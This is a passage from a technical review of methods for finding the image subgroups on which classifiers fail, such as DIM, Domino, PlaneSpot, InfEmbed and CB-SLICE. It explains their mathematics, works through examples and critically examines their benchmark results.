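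DIM takes the images of one class and finds directions in CLIP space along which the embeddings vary together with these records. The technique is called *partial least squares* (PLS). Let *x* be an image's embedding and *z* its record, both measured as differences from the class average. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the unit vectors *w* (in embedding space) and *h* (in record space) for which the scores *u* = *w*·*x* and *v* = *h*·*z* have the largest covariance, E[*uv*].
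2. Regress the embedding on *u* and the record on *v*. The coefficients are α = E[*ux*]/E[*u*²] and β = E[*vz*]/E[*v*²].
3. Subtract the explained parts, replacing *x* with *x* − *u*α and *z* with *z* − *v*β.

After *n* rounds, the original embedding equals *u*₁α₁ + … + *u*ₙαₙ plus a remainder, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the candidate directions.

The first step has an exact solution. If the rows of a matrix *X* are the embeddings of the *N* images and the rows of a matrix *Z* are their records, the covariance of the scores is *w*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Zh*/*N*. It is largest when *w* and *h* are the first left and right singular vectors of the cross-covariance matrix *X*ᵀ*Z*, and the maximum is the largest singular value divided by *N*.

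*Principal component analysis* (PCA), the closest alternative to PLS, chooses *w* to maximise the variance of *u* without using the record. In photographs of aquatic mammals, PCA might choose a direction that separates close-ups from distant shots, even if the classifier handles both equally well. PLS would not favour that direction unless it was related to the record. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PLS with PCA, DIM recovered the known subgroups less well.

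### A four-image example

Suppose a class has four images. The first coordinate of the embedding represents the background, and the second represents a nearby object. The record also has two entries, such as the logits early and late in training, again measured from the class average.

| Image | Embedding | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
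| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The top-left entry of *X*ᵀ*Z* is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 4, the bottom-right entry is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and the other two are zero. The largest singular value is 4, so PLS first returns *w*₁ = (1, 0), the background axis, with a covariance of 4/4 = 1.

The scores *u*₁ are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the regression gives α₁ = (1, 0). Subtraction reduces the embeddings and records of A and B to zero and leaves C and D unchanged. The only non-zero entry in the new cross-covariance matrix is the 2, so the second direction is *w*₂ = (0, 1), the object axis, with a covariance of 0.5.

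PCA can't separate the background axis from the object axis, because the embeddings have a variance of 0.5 along both axes and every direction in between. PCA could equally well return two diagonals.

If the records are replaced with a single signal that is 1 for A and C and −1 for B and D, the matrix *X*ᵀ*Z* becomes the column (2, 2), and the only direction is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. A and C both score 0.71, although one differs from the average in its background and the other in its object. Subtraction then reduces the signal to zero, so nothing is left to pair with the difference between background and object that remains in the embeddings.

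PLS cannot return more directions than the record has independent entries, so the three numbers from the final epoch would allow at most three. Zhang and colleagues need the longer record because they use five directions for each class of CIFAR-100 and ten for each class of Breeds, a subset of ImageNet whose 13 classes each have ten subgroups. However, neighbouring epochs tend to give similar numbers, so the later directions may depend on small differences between them.

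The result also depends on the relative sizes of the signals. Doubling the second entry of each record makes both singular values 4, so PLS has the same tie as PCA. Tripling it makes the values 4 and 6, and the object axis comes first. DIM's record combines correctness, which is 0 or 1, with logits and losses, which have no fixed range. Rescaling each entry to the same variance removes the effect of units, but it is also a choice about how much each signal should count.

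Rare subgroups are also at a disadvantage. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share π of the class and differs from the rest by δ along some direction and by Δ in some entry of the record. The covariance between the two is π(1 − π)δΔ, which is 0.25δΔ for half the class and 0.0475δΔ for 5% of it. The product δΔ must therefore be about five times as large for the rarer subgroup to come first. Later rounds can still find it if *n* is large enough.

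### Hard and soft pseudo-labels

Once it has the directions, DIM computes *n* scores for every image in a held-out validation set. The highest score determines the image's *hard* pseudo-label. DIM then measures the classifier's accuracy on each of the resulting groups and marks the *k* least accurate groups as biased. Under the median definition, *k* is half the number of subgroups, rounded down.

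Labeling each image by its highest-scoring direction works poorly when both ends of a direction are meaningful. In the example with two record entries, image B scores −1 on the background direction and 0 on the object direction, so it gets the object label, although its object is average and its background is unusual. The same rule gives D the background label. The resulting groups, {A, D} and {B, C}, both mix the two causes.

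The sign of a direction is also arbitrary, because replacing *w*₁ and *h*₁ with −*w*₁ and −*h*₁ does not change the covariance. After this sign flip, the groups are {B, D} and {A, C}. A safer procedure would treat the two ends of each direction as separate candidates and measure accuracy at each.

Zhang and colleagues also use *soft* pseudo-labels, which keep all *n* scores, because one image may contain several biases and so belong to several subgroups. A hard label would lose nearly half of this information for an image with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Soft scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they have to be rescaled before they can be used as shares of membership.

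### Right angles and straight lines

The subtraction step puts every pair of directions at right angles and makes their scores uncorrelated over the images used for fitting. For the first direction, the regression formula gives *w*₁·α₁ = 1, so the remainder *x* − *u*₁α₁ has a score of zero along *w*₁. Every later direction is therefore at right angles to *w*₁.

The true directions of different cues need not be at right angles in CLIP space. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and PLS finds the first exactly, its other directions can have a cosine similarity of at most √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8, with the second, because PLS directions are at right angles to each other.

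Uncorrelated scores suit cues that vary independently within a class, as the background and the object do in UrbanCars. They are less suited to mutually exclusive subgroups, such as beavers and whales, because memberships in such subgroups are negatively correlated. With five equally common subgroups, the correlation between any two memberships is −0.25.

The five subgroup centres add up to zero when measured from the class average, so they differ along at most four independent directions. A fifth direction at right angles to those four must describe something other than the average differences between the animals. Yet Zhang and colleagues test how well DIM recovers subgroups on CIFAR-100 and Breeds, where each image belongs to only one subgroup. DIM's directions may still be useful there, but they can't all match the subgroups exactly.

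PLS also assumes that the record rises or falls steadily along a direction. Suppose a classifier fails on cars that look very small or very large in the picture but does well on the rest. If size takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the error is 1, 0 and 1, their covariance is zero, so PLS would miss the pattern in this signal. No single flat boundary could separate the errors from the correct answers either. A mixture model could fit one component to the small cars and another to the large ones.

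### Cues that CLIP may not encode

None of these methods can find a cue in CLIP space if CLIP gives the same embedding to images with and without it. CLIP learned from captions, where people seldom mention a faint watermark or the make of a scanner. Eyuboglu and colleagues expect CLIP to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so they trained embeddings for chest X-rays on pairs of images and radiologists' reports.

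A cue that CLIP does encode may still be hard to find if the main object dominates the embedding. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts each class's average embedding to shift the emphasis from the object to its surroundings, then reduces the number of dimensions and clusters the images. This can group images from different classes that share a setting. The subtraction would not affect a method that clusters each class separately, because subtracting the same vector from every embedding in a class leaves the distances between them unchanged.

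The classifier's own activations are the natural alternative, since any cue that affects its decision must pass through them. Eyuboglu and colleagues found these activations worse than CLIP embeddings overall, but the gap was much smaller for subgroups created by a correlated cue.

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split these activations directly. They cut the images into patches and express each patch's activations as a weighted sum of a few *concept vectors*, with no negative numbers in the vectors or the weights. A concept can be present or absent but never negative, which avoids the problem of directions with two ends. The vectors need not be at right angles, and an image can contain several concepts.

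Vitry and colleagues look for suspicious concepts by slightly changing each misclassified image's activations in the direction that lowers the loss. If "sea" is a shortcut for "waterbird", this step should add "sea" to the activations for a waterbird the network missed, and remove it from those for a landbird the network called a waterbird. A concept's bias score is the average of how often each of these changes happens, minus how often the reverse does. They expect core features to change less, since a misclassified waterbird still has a waterbird's body. This is less certain when fog or a branch hides the bird.

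The patches limit what the method can find. It found background cues reliably on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it picked up local features such as hair length and lips and not gender as a whole. Vitry and colleagues suggest that information about gender is spread over the face, so no single patch contains it. They also warn that one bias may be spread over several concepts, and that removing those concepts can take useful features with it. (Class-wise PCA and sparse autoencoders also split a network's own activations, and appear later with ordinary trained classifiers.)

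Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, go further and change the classifier to a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. They select the concepts that would change the prediction most if someone overrode them, and fit a mixture model to those concepts' scores on misclassified images. They argue that methods based on CLIP describe errors in terms unconnected to the classifier's own reasoning, and may inherit CLIP's biases. Their approach avoids these problems, but it requires a suitable list of concepts and usually training images labelled with them. It cannot detect a cue that is missing from the list, just as a method using CLIP cannot detect a cue that CLIP doesn't encode.

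### Choosing the number of directions

DIM assumes, for simplicity, that every class has the same number of subgroups and that the user knows this number. Both assumptions hold by construction in CIFAR-100 and Breeds, but not in ordinary data, where one class may have two weak subgroups and another none. For Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues and no subgroup labels, Zhang and colleagues set the number of subgroups per class, *n*, to 5.

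The paper's own test of *n* can't show when to stop adding directions. The test varied *n* from 2 to 10 on CIFAR-100 and matched the directions to the five known subgroups in each class. The similarity score kept rising, from 9.9 to 29.9. An extra direction leaves the earlier ones unchanged and gives the matching one more candidate, so it can't make the best match worse, even if the direction is meaningless.

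Setting *n* too low misses subgroups, while setting it too high can split one cause across several candidates. Vitry and colleagues extracted ten concepts per class on Waterbirds and flagged an average of 4.3 per network. The dataset has only one planted cue, so the number of flagged candidates does not show how many biases there are.

The mixture methods also require choosing the number of components. Yenamandra and colleagues choose a large number and use the accuracy ranking to pick out the weak components. Konforti and colleagues propose increasing the number until the fitting loss levels off. On a set of handwritten digit pairs with known weak subgroups, the loss leveled off between five and ten components, the same range in which recovery of the subgroups stopped improving. This is the best of these criteria because it needs no subgroup labels, but they demonstrated it on only one simple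 dataset.

### Images with two biases

An image can belong to two weak subgroups. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) allows this in its definition, but algorithms often do not. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), most methods treat subgroups as separate regions of the embedding space or as combinations of predefined attributes. Eyuboglu and colleagues allow subgroups to overlap in their problem definition, but their mixture model draws each image from a single component.

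A mixture model gives each image a probability for every component. These probabilities add up to 1, so 50% for each of two components means that the image is equally likely to have come from either one, not that it belongs to both.

A clustering method needs 2^*m* clusters per class to represent every combination of *m* two-valued cues, while a method that uses directions needs only *m* directions. In UrbanCars, only 10 of the 4,000 training images in each class have both cues flipped, which is very few for fitting a cluster in a space with many dimensions. A direction-based method can learn a background direction and an object direction from the much larger groups with one cue flipped. It can then combine them if each cue shifts the embedding in roughly the same way whether or not the other is flipped.

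Hard pseudo-labels throw this advantage away. Take a classifier that fails only when the background and the object are both flipped, and suppose DIM has found both directions. A flipped background scores 1.1 and a normal one −1.1, while a flipped object scores 1 and a normal one −1. The four combinations are equally common in the validation set:

| Flipped | Background score | Object score | Hard pseudo-label | Accuracy |
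|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −1.1 | −1 | object | 100% |
| background only | 1.1 | −1 | background | 100% |
| object only | −1.1 | 1 | object | 100% |
| both | 1.1 | 1 | background | 0% |

The background group has an accuracy of 50% and the object group has an accuracy of 100%, so DIM attributes the failure to the background alone, although the failure requires both cues. The soft labels preserve the evidence that both cues are needed, because only the failing images score high on both directions.

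Using that evidence means measuring accuracy on combinations of scores, and the number of combinations again grows exponentially with the number of directions. Dividing each of five directions into high and low gives 32 combinations. A broad class of CIFAR-100 has 500 test images, or about 16 per combination if they are spread evenly.

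## Tests against subgroups that are already known

To check whether a discovery method works, researchers can run it on data with known subgroups while hiding the subgroup labels from it. Finding groups of images with many errors isn't enough. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a random sample of misclassified images has zero accuracy but no common theme. A group with a theme can also mislead. If a classifier is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% wrongly suggests that the classifier always fails on such photographs.

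### DIM on CIFAR-100 and Breeds

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, each made up of five fine categories, and a ResNet-34 on the 13 classes of Breeds, each made up of ten. Neither network was trained on the fine labels. DIM then found as many directions in each class as there were true subgroups, and Zhang and colleagues compared these directions with the subgroups' names.

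For each subgroup, they used CLIP to embed the phrase "a photo of" followed by its name. If *w*ᵢ are the directions and *t*ⱼ are the text embeddings, the score is the largest value of

**Σᵢ |cos(*w*ᵢ, *t*_σ(i))|**

over all one-to-one matchings σ. Suppose one direction has absolute cosines of 0.3 with "beaver" and 0.25 with "whale", and another has 0.2 and 0.05. Matching the first to "beaver" and the second to "whale" gives 0.35, while the reverse gives 0.45. The score is therefore 0.45, although the first direction is closer to "beaver".

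Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each method identified the biased subgroups:

| Method | CIFAR-100 similarity | CIFAR-100 detection | Breeds similarity | Breeds detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 22.97 | 57.5% | 24.15 | 61.5% |
| DIM given the true subgroups | 22.03 | 57.5% | 25.26 | 61.5% |
| DIM with PCA | 10.76 | 52.5% | 7.56 | 53.8% |
| Domino | 12.20 | 35.0% | 10.3 | 38.4% |
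| Jain and colleagues | 3.06 | 45.0% | 3.45 | 46.1% |

In the second row, DIM used the true subgroups in place of the classifier's training record.

DIM clearly beats the earlier methods on similarity, but it is hard to say how good a score of 22.97 is. Zhang and colleagues report the scores as percentages without saying whether they divide the sum by the number of subgroups. Chance levels, which they don't give, suggest that they do. In 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP embeddings, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of √(2/(512π)), or about 3.5%, with any given text. If the scores were sums, PCA and Domino would do worse on CIFAR-100 than five random directions, which would add up to about 18%. DIM itself would do worse on Breeds than ten random directions, which would add up to about 35%.

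If the scores are averages, DIM's directions have a mean cosine of 0.23 with their matched texts on CIFAR-100. Chance would give at most about 0.07, even with the best matching chosen, so the directions are far from random. This doesn't prove that they distinguish the subgroups, because all five texts begin with the same words and describe related things, which makes their embeddings similar. If the texts were identical, five perpendicular directions could still have an average cosine of up to 1/√5, or 0.45, without distinguishing anything. But DIM's directions describe differences within a class, so they may pick up little of what the texts share. Subtracting the average text embedding before the comparison would show whether the directions distinguish the subgroups.

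The absolute value causes another problem. A direction pointing away from "beaver" scores as highly as one pointing towards it, even though the first direction would rank the photographs that look least like beavers highest.

The comparison with Jain and colleagues is also uneven. Their method finds one direction per class, whose two ends count as two subgroups, while DIM has five chances to match five texts. With two directions, DIM scores 9.9, against 6.1 for Domino and 3.1 for Jain and colleagues, so DIM still leads but by much less. Zhang and colleagues note that in Jain and colleagues' method, the end meant to represent errors contributes only 0.82 of the 3.06 points. If they divided the cosine by five to get this figure, the cosine was 0.041, about what a random direction would get.

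### How often DIM finds the weak subgroups

The detection rate is closer to what a user needs. With five subgroups per class, the median rule marks two as biased, which makes 40 in the 20 classes of CIFAR-100. The percentages fit this count:

| Method | Biased subgroups found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| DIM | 23 |
| DIM with PCA | 21 |
| Jain and colleagues | 18 |
| Random choice, on average | 16 |
| Domino | 14 |

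Picking two of the five at random in every class would find 40% of them, or 16, on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. DIM scores 2.6 standard deviations above this average, so its result is probably not due to chance. Domino and the method of Jain and colleagues each score within one standard deviation of the average. Domino is at a disadvantage here because it fits a single mixture to the whole dataset.

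Zhang and colleagues argue that the classifier's training record is crucial because DIM does worse with PCA than with PLS. The similarity scores support this, but DIM detects only two more of the 40 subgroups with PLS than with PCA, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Breeds percentages are harder to interpret. The rule marks five of the ten subgroups in each class as biased, or 65 across the 13 classes, and random choice would find half of them on average. But every reported rate is a multiple of 1/13, which would be an unlikely coincidence if Zhang and colleagues had scored the 65 subgroups separately. They may have scored each class once instead. In that case, DIM leads PCA by a single class, and the chance level depends on what they counted as a success.

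Giving DIM the true subgroups did not raise its detection rate on either dataset, so a better training record is unlikely to help much. The limit must lie in CLIP's embeddings or in how DIM turns them into directions and labels. Two likely causes are the hard pseudo-labels and the requirement that the directions be at right angles, which suits mutually exclusive subgroups badly.

The test can't measure false alarms because the median rule gives every CIFAR-100 class exactly two biased subgroups. To count false alarms, researchers need a classifier for which they know every weakness.

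### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to provide classifiers whose *blindspots* are known. A blindspot is a set of images that a person could describe and on which the classifier does much worse. SpotCheck generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text on a plain or noisy background, and the classifier has to say whether a picture contains a square. The objects vary in size, colour, texture and other features.

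To create a blindspot, Plumb and colleagues chose a combination of features, such as blue striped squares with orange text on a noisy background. They gave every training image with that combination the wrong label and kept the test labels correct. The trained ResNet-18s were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. Plumb and colleagues made 100 configurations, each with its own dataset and classifier. Six to eight features varied in each dataset, and each classifier had one to three blindspots defined by five to seven features.

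A discovery method returns up to ten groups of images. The *precision* of a group *H* for a blindspot *B* is the share of its images that lie in the blindspot:

**precision(*H*, *B*) = |*H* ∩ *B*| / |*H*|.**

A returned group belongs to blindspot *B* if its precision is at least 0.8. The method has found *B* if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of *B*'s images. The *discovery rate* is the share of blindspots found, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that belong to no blindspot. Plumb and colleagues calculate the false discovery rate only for configurations where the method found at least one blindspot.

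Suppose a blindspot has 100 images and a method returns three groups with no images in common:

| Group | Images | In the blindspot | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 0.17 |

The first two groups belong to the blindspot and together contain 83 of its images, so the method has found it. The third group is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate is one in three. Combining groups is reasonable when a method returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately, since a user could work out that the problem is zebras. Combining groups does not improve the score of a method that merges two blindspots into one group.

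Plumb and colleagues compared Domino with three methods that do not use CLIP. Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a network trained to resist small adversarial changes. Spotlight looks for dense regions of high loss among the classifier's own activations. PlaneSpot, their own method, compresses those activations to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate, and fits a mixture model. They ran the same tests on photographs from COCO and OpenImages, two large collections with labelled objects:

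| Method | Discovery, SpotCheck | False discovery, SpotCheck | Discovery, COCO | Discovery, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The photographs were much harder, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.5 for COCO and the coverage threshold to 0.3 for OpenImages. They could not calculate false discovery rates for the photographs, because a classifier trained on them probably has blindspots besides the planted ones.

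The results also depend on how well the embedding suits the images. Replacing CLIP with the classifier's own activations raised Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck from 0.64 to 0.80. Domino did better than Spotlight on COCO, and Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP works better on photographs because it was trained on similar images.

PlaneSpot found many more blindspots when it used the classifier's confidence. On the 20 configurations used for tuning, its discovery rate was 0.57 without the confidence coordinate and 0.95 when that coordinate had a weight of only 0.025. This is stronger evidence for using the classifier's behaviour than the comparison between DIM and PCA, at least when the classifier fails on nearly every image in the blindspot.

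Users can't tune settings against the true blindspots, because they don't know what those are. Domino's discovery rate on the tuning set ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, depending on how much weight it gave to errors. Two settings of Spotlight had the same overall rate of 0.88 but differed markedly in how well they found blindspots defined by five, six or seven features. There may be no single setting that finds all the blindspots of one classifier.

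### The effect of several blindspots

As the number of blindspots rose from one to three, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Earlier tests mostly planted a single blindspot, so their results were too optimistic.

Methods commonly missed blindspots because they merged several into one group. Plumb and colleagues checked where each method had put the images from the blindspots it missed. For PlaneSpot, 57% of these images were in groups that combined several blindspots, and 42% were in groups with too many images from outside any blindspot. For the other methods, between 33% and 39% of the images were in merged groups.

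Plumb and colleagues examined ten configurations where PlaneSpot heavily merged blindspots, to check whether the embedding had placed them together. In eight of the ten, a person could easily see separate blindspots in the two-dimensional plot, so the clustering had caused the merging. A better clustering method or a person looking at the plot could have separated them.

The COCO experiments were harder to interpret because the classifiers did not always learn the planted blindspots. Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and again planted blindspots by mislabelling images. Some blindspots involved one type of object, such as zebras, and others were more specific, such as elephants with people. A network trained on mislabelled elephants with people might still recognise them in new photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore kept a configuration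 only if recall was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted blindspot than outside it, which left 65 of 90.

The share of learned blindspots that were of the more specific kind fell from 54% when there was one blindspot per classifier to 47% when there were two and 40% when there were three, so the failures to learn were not random. Specific blindspots are also harder to discover, so classifiers with more blindspots had an easier mix, which could hide part of the harm from having several.

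Plumb and colleagues removed the confound by varying one factor at a time. In 82 configurations, they used only single-object blindspots and varied their number. In another 70, they gave each classifier one blindspot and varied only its specificity. Discovery still generally got worse as the number of blindspots grew, and specific blindspots were still harder to find. Domino beat PlaneSpot when a classifier had one single-object blindspot, but PlaneSpot beat Domino when there were several. A test with one blindspot could therefore lead a user to pick the wrong method for a classifier with several.

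### Grouping errors by the training images behind them

None of these methods checks whether the errors in a group have the same cause. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) propose defining two errors as having the same cause if the same training images contributed to both.

InfEmbed, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses *influence functions*, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if the network were retrained without a particular training image. Each test image then has a list of influences, one for every training image. These lists are too long to cluster directly, so InfEmbed gives each image a shorter *influence embedding*, usually of 100 numbers. The dot product of a training image's embedding and a test image's embedding equals the estimated influence of the training image on the test image. InfEmbed then groups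 the test images by their embeddings with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

If the calculation includes only the network's last layer, two images *x* and *x*′ tend to fall in the same group when the following product is large:

**(*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) × *a*·*a*′.**

Here *y* is the true label written as a vector of zeros and a one, *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities, and *a* is the input to the last layer. Suppose the network gives two waterbirds a 10% chance of being waterbirds. Each has *y* − *p* = (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. The factor is 0.18 when one of them is paired with a waterbird that gets a 90% chance, and −1.62 when it is paired with a landbird that gets a 90% chance of being a waterbird. InfEmbed therefore separates opposite errors without a setting like Domino's γ, which controls how much errors count.

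Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 models with planted errors. The errors come from making some examples rare, adding a spurious correlation or giving some examples wrong labels. They measured Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the true group.

| Images | Cause of errors | Domino | InfEmbed |
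|---|---|---|---|
| natural | rare examples | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| natural | spurious correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| natural | wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| medical | rare examples | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| medical | spurious correlation | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| medical | wrong labels | 0.58 | 0.73 |

InfEmbed does better in all six cases, but its lead on spurious correlations in medical images is only 0.02. According to *GH-ESD*, most studies use measures like precision@10 because discovered groups can split or merge the true ones, which makes recall depend on how researchers match them. Precision@10 avoids that choice, but it ignores all but the top ten images in each group.

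On SpotCheck, InfEmbed had a discovery rate of 0.91 and a false discovery rate of 0.15. Wang and colleagues used only some of SpotCheck's features, so the fair comparison is with their own run of PlaneSpot, which had a discovery rate of 0.85 and a false discovery rate of 0.07. The difference in discovery rate is within the reported uncertainty of 0.09, and InfEmbed's false discovery rate was about twice PlaneSpot's.

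In another test, Wang and colleagues planted a shortcut. They trained networks to sort X-rays of hands into five age groups and added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one group. The test images had no mark, so the network should fail on that group. For each of the three marks, the worst set of images that InfEmbed found came from that group. They also listed the training images that did the most to raise the loss on this set, and about 80% of them had the planted mark. These marked images came from the same age group as the test images whose loss they raised. Training images from the same class would normally lower the loss, so this is a useful sign that the network had learned the mark. A person still has to notice what the images have in common. Each network also had only one planted mark.

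### CB-SLICE and the advantage of clustering only errors

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE, which clusters errors by the concepts behind them, on four datasets with two known weak subgroups each. In Waterbirds, these are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In MetaShift, cats are usually indoors and dogs are usually outdoors, so the weak subgroups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The task in MNIST-Sum is to add two handwritten digits. The researchers coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red and removed 90% of the pairs of twos.

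They report Precision@10 and a second measure, *matched group frequency*. This is the share of all the images in a discovered group, not just the top ten, that belong to the known subgroup matched to it. For concept bottleneck models trained in one stage, the results were:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE, Precision@10 | Domino, Precision@10 | CB-SLICE, group frequency | Domino, group frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
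| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The second measure adds a lot of information because it covers images beyond the top ten. On MetaShift, Domino nearly matches CB-SLICE in the top ten images, but most of the images in Domino's groups come from outside the known subgroup. GEORGE, an older method that clusters the classifier's activations, did better, with a Precision@10 of 0.84 and a group frequency of 0.72.

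CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it clusters only misclassified images, while Domino clusters all of them. The subgroup sizes and accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report show how much this matters. On Waterbirds, their network made about 95 errors on 3,696 validation images:

| Misclassified birds | Background | Errors | Share of the class's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds | water | 30 | 79% |
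| landbirds | land | 8 | 21% |
| waterbirds | land | 16 | 28% |
| waterbirds | water | 41 | 72% |

Listing the errors in each class, with no discovery method, would therefore give an average group frequency of 0.53, more than twice Domino's score. CB-SLICE's 0.76 improves on this simple list, but by much less than it improves on Domino.

On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues also used more groups for CB-SLICE (ten) than for Domino (four). They chose Domino's number with a general measure of cluster quality. Four groups covering thousands of images can hardly isolate 44 waterbirds on land.

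CB-SLICE's list of concepts already included the cues it was supposed to find. The Waterbirds list includes four backgrounds along with 112 features of the birds, and the MNIST-Sum list includes "red". HiBug2, a competing method, also received the concept labels and did worse on all four datasets, so having the list is not enough to do well. But the test doesn't cover cues missing from the list, which are CB-SLICE's main weakness.

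A group made up only of errors also gives little information about how often the classifier fails. The network correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, so this weak subgroup, which researchers use as the correct answer, is broader than the actual failure. Konforti and colleagues find that size matters as well, since about 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" are waterbirds. A landbird on water is therefore at particular risk of being misclassified if the network treats it as medium-sized.

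### Subclasses and wrong labels as substitutes for shortcuts

The tests on CIFAR-100 and Breeds measure how well a method separates kinds of animals and objects. I think this is a poor measure of how well it finds shortcuts. CLIP should encode a beaver, the main object in its picture, much better than a faint watermark. A method could separate beavers from whales well and miss the watermark, or separate them badly and still find a conspicuous background.

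Planted blindspots come closer because researchers know what made the classifier fail. But wrong labels are a strange cause of failure, and Plumb and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such blindspots resemble natural ones. They tried alternatives on 50 configurations:

| Change to the training images in the blindspots | Configurations where the network learned every blindspot |
|---|---|
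| all labels wrong | 50 of 50 |
| each label flipped with 50% probability | 36 of 50 |
| each label flipped with 30% probability | 5 of 50 |
| images left out | 0 of 50 |

Leaving the images out of training never created a full set of blindspots. The networks could apparently recognise a square in a new combination of features, at least in these simple pictures. Natural failures often involve images that are rare in training, so the method that worked best for creating blindspots in SpotCheck is also the least realistic.

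Wrong labels may also make blindspots easier to discover. To fit these labels, a network has to recognise the exact combination of features that defines the blindspot and treat it as an exception. Its activations are then likely to set those images apart, which would help methods such as PlaneSpot. A network that relies on the background need not represent its failures as a separate kind of image, and may represent a waterbird on land in the same way as a landbird.

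On natural images in dcbench, both methods were also less precise when the errors came from a spurious correlation than when they came from wrong labels. Domino's precision was 0.45 for spurious correlations and 0.60 for wrong labels, and InfEmbed's was 0.55 and 0.67. The pattern is less consistent for medical images, where Domino did slightly better on spurious correlations. SpotCheck scores are therefore more useful for learning what makes discovery harder, such as a larger number of blindspots, than for predicting how many natural shortcuts a method will find.

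These tests also leave out images with two biases. The subclasses in CIFAR-100 and Breeds do not overlap, and neither do the known weak subgroups in Waterbirds or MetaShift. SpotCheck rules out overlap by requiring any two blindspots to specify different values for at least two of the same features. A method can therefore score perfectly without recognising that one image has both a misleading background and a misleading object. UrbanCars has labels for both cues, so it could be used to test this directly.

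## How candidates are named and the names checked

A direction in CLIP space is a list of several hundred numbers, and a cluster is a list of images, but a developer who wants more training photographs of the kind the classifier fails on needs a phrase that describes what to photograph. The phrase also implies that the classifier does worse on images that fit it, which can be false even if the phrase describes the discovered images well.

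### Retrieval and summary in DIM

Zhang and colleagues name a direction by finding captioned images near it and having ChatGPT summarise the captions. To find the images, they embed the text "a photo of {class}", add the direction, rescale the sum to length 1, and retrieve the nearest images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image–text pairs from the web. For the CIFAR-100 class "large man-made outdoor things", searches for the two weak directions returned images of bridges and roads.

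Let *t* be the text embedding, *w* the direction and *x* the embedding of a LAION image, all of length 1. The search ranks images by

**cos(*t* + *w*, *x*) = (*t*·*x* + *w*·*x*) / ‖*t* + *w*‖.**

The denominator is the same for every image, so the ranking depends on the similarity to the class name plus the score along the direction. Suppose that for "aquatic mammals" a beaver photograph has values of 0.25 and 0.10, and a dolphin photograph has 0.25 and −0.10. The totals are 0.35 and 0.15, so the beaver ranks first. But a riverbank with no animal could have values of 0.15 and 0.22, and its total of 0.37 would rank above both. The search can therefore return a typical background instead of an image of the class.

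The sign of a PLS direction is arbitrary, so the search could also use −*w*, which would put the dolphin before the beaver. Either search produces a tidy set of photographs and a plausible name. The name refers to the end of the direction where DIM measures accuracy, but a weak subgroup at the other end stays unnamed. Searching with both *t* + *w* and *t* − *w* would help name it.

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, which can also make it unreliable to add an image direction to a text embedding. If the gap between the regions is the same vector for every image, it adds the same amount to every total and leaves the order unchanged. But if the gap depends on the content, the word "beaver" may not shift a text embedding in the same direction as a beaver shifts an image embedding. The class name and the direction would then raise the totals of different images.

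The captions also describe LAION's photographs, which the classifier has never processed. In Hard ImageNet, for example, one summary for the class "balance beam" was "the women's uneven bars event", which uses a different apparatus. Captioning the highest-scoring validation images instead would keep the name closer to the classifier's own data and remove the dependence on LAION-5B. LAION, the nonprofit that built the collection, withdrew it in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Anyone repeating DIM's naming step would have to search that version or another collection, and might get different names.

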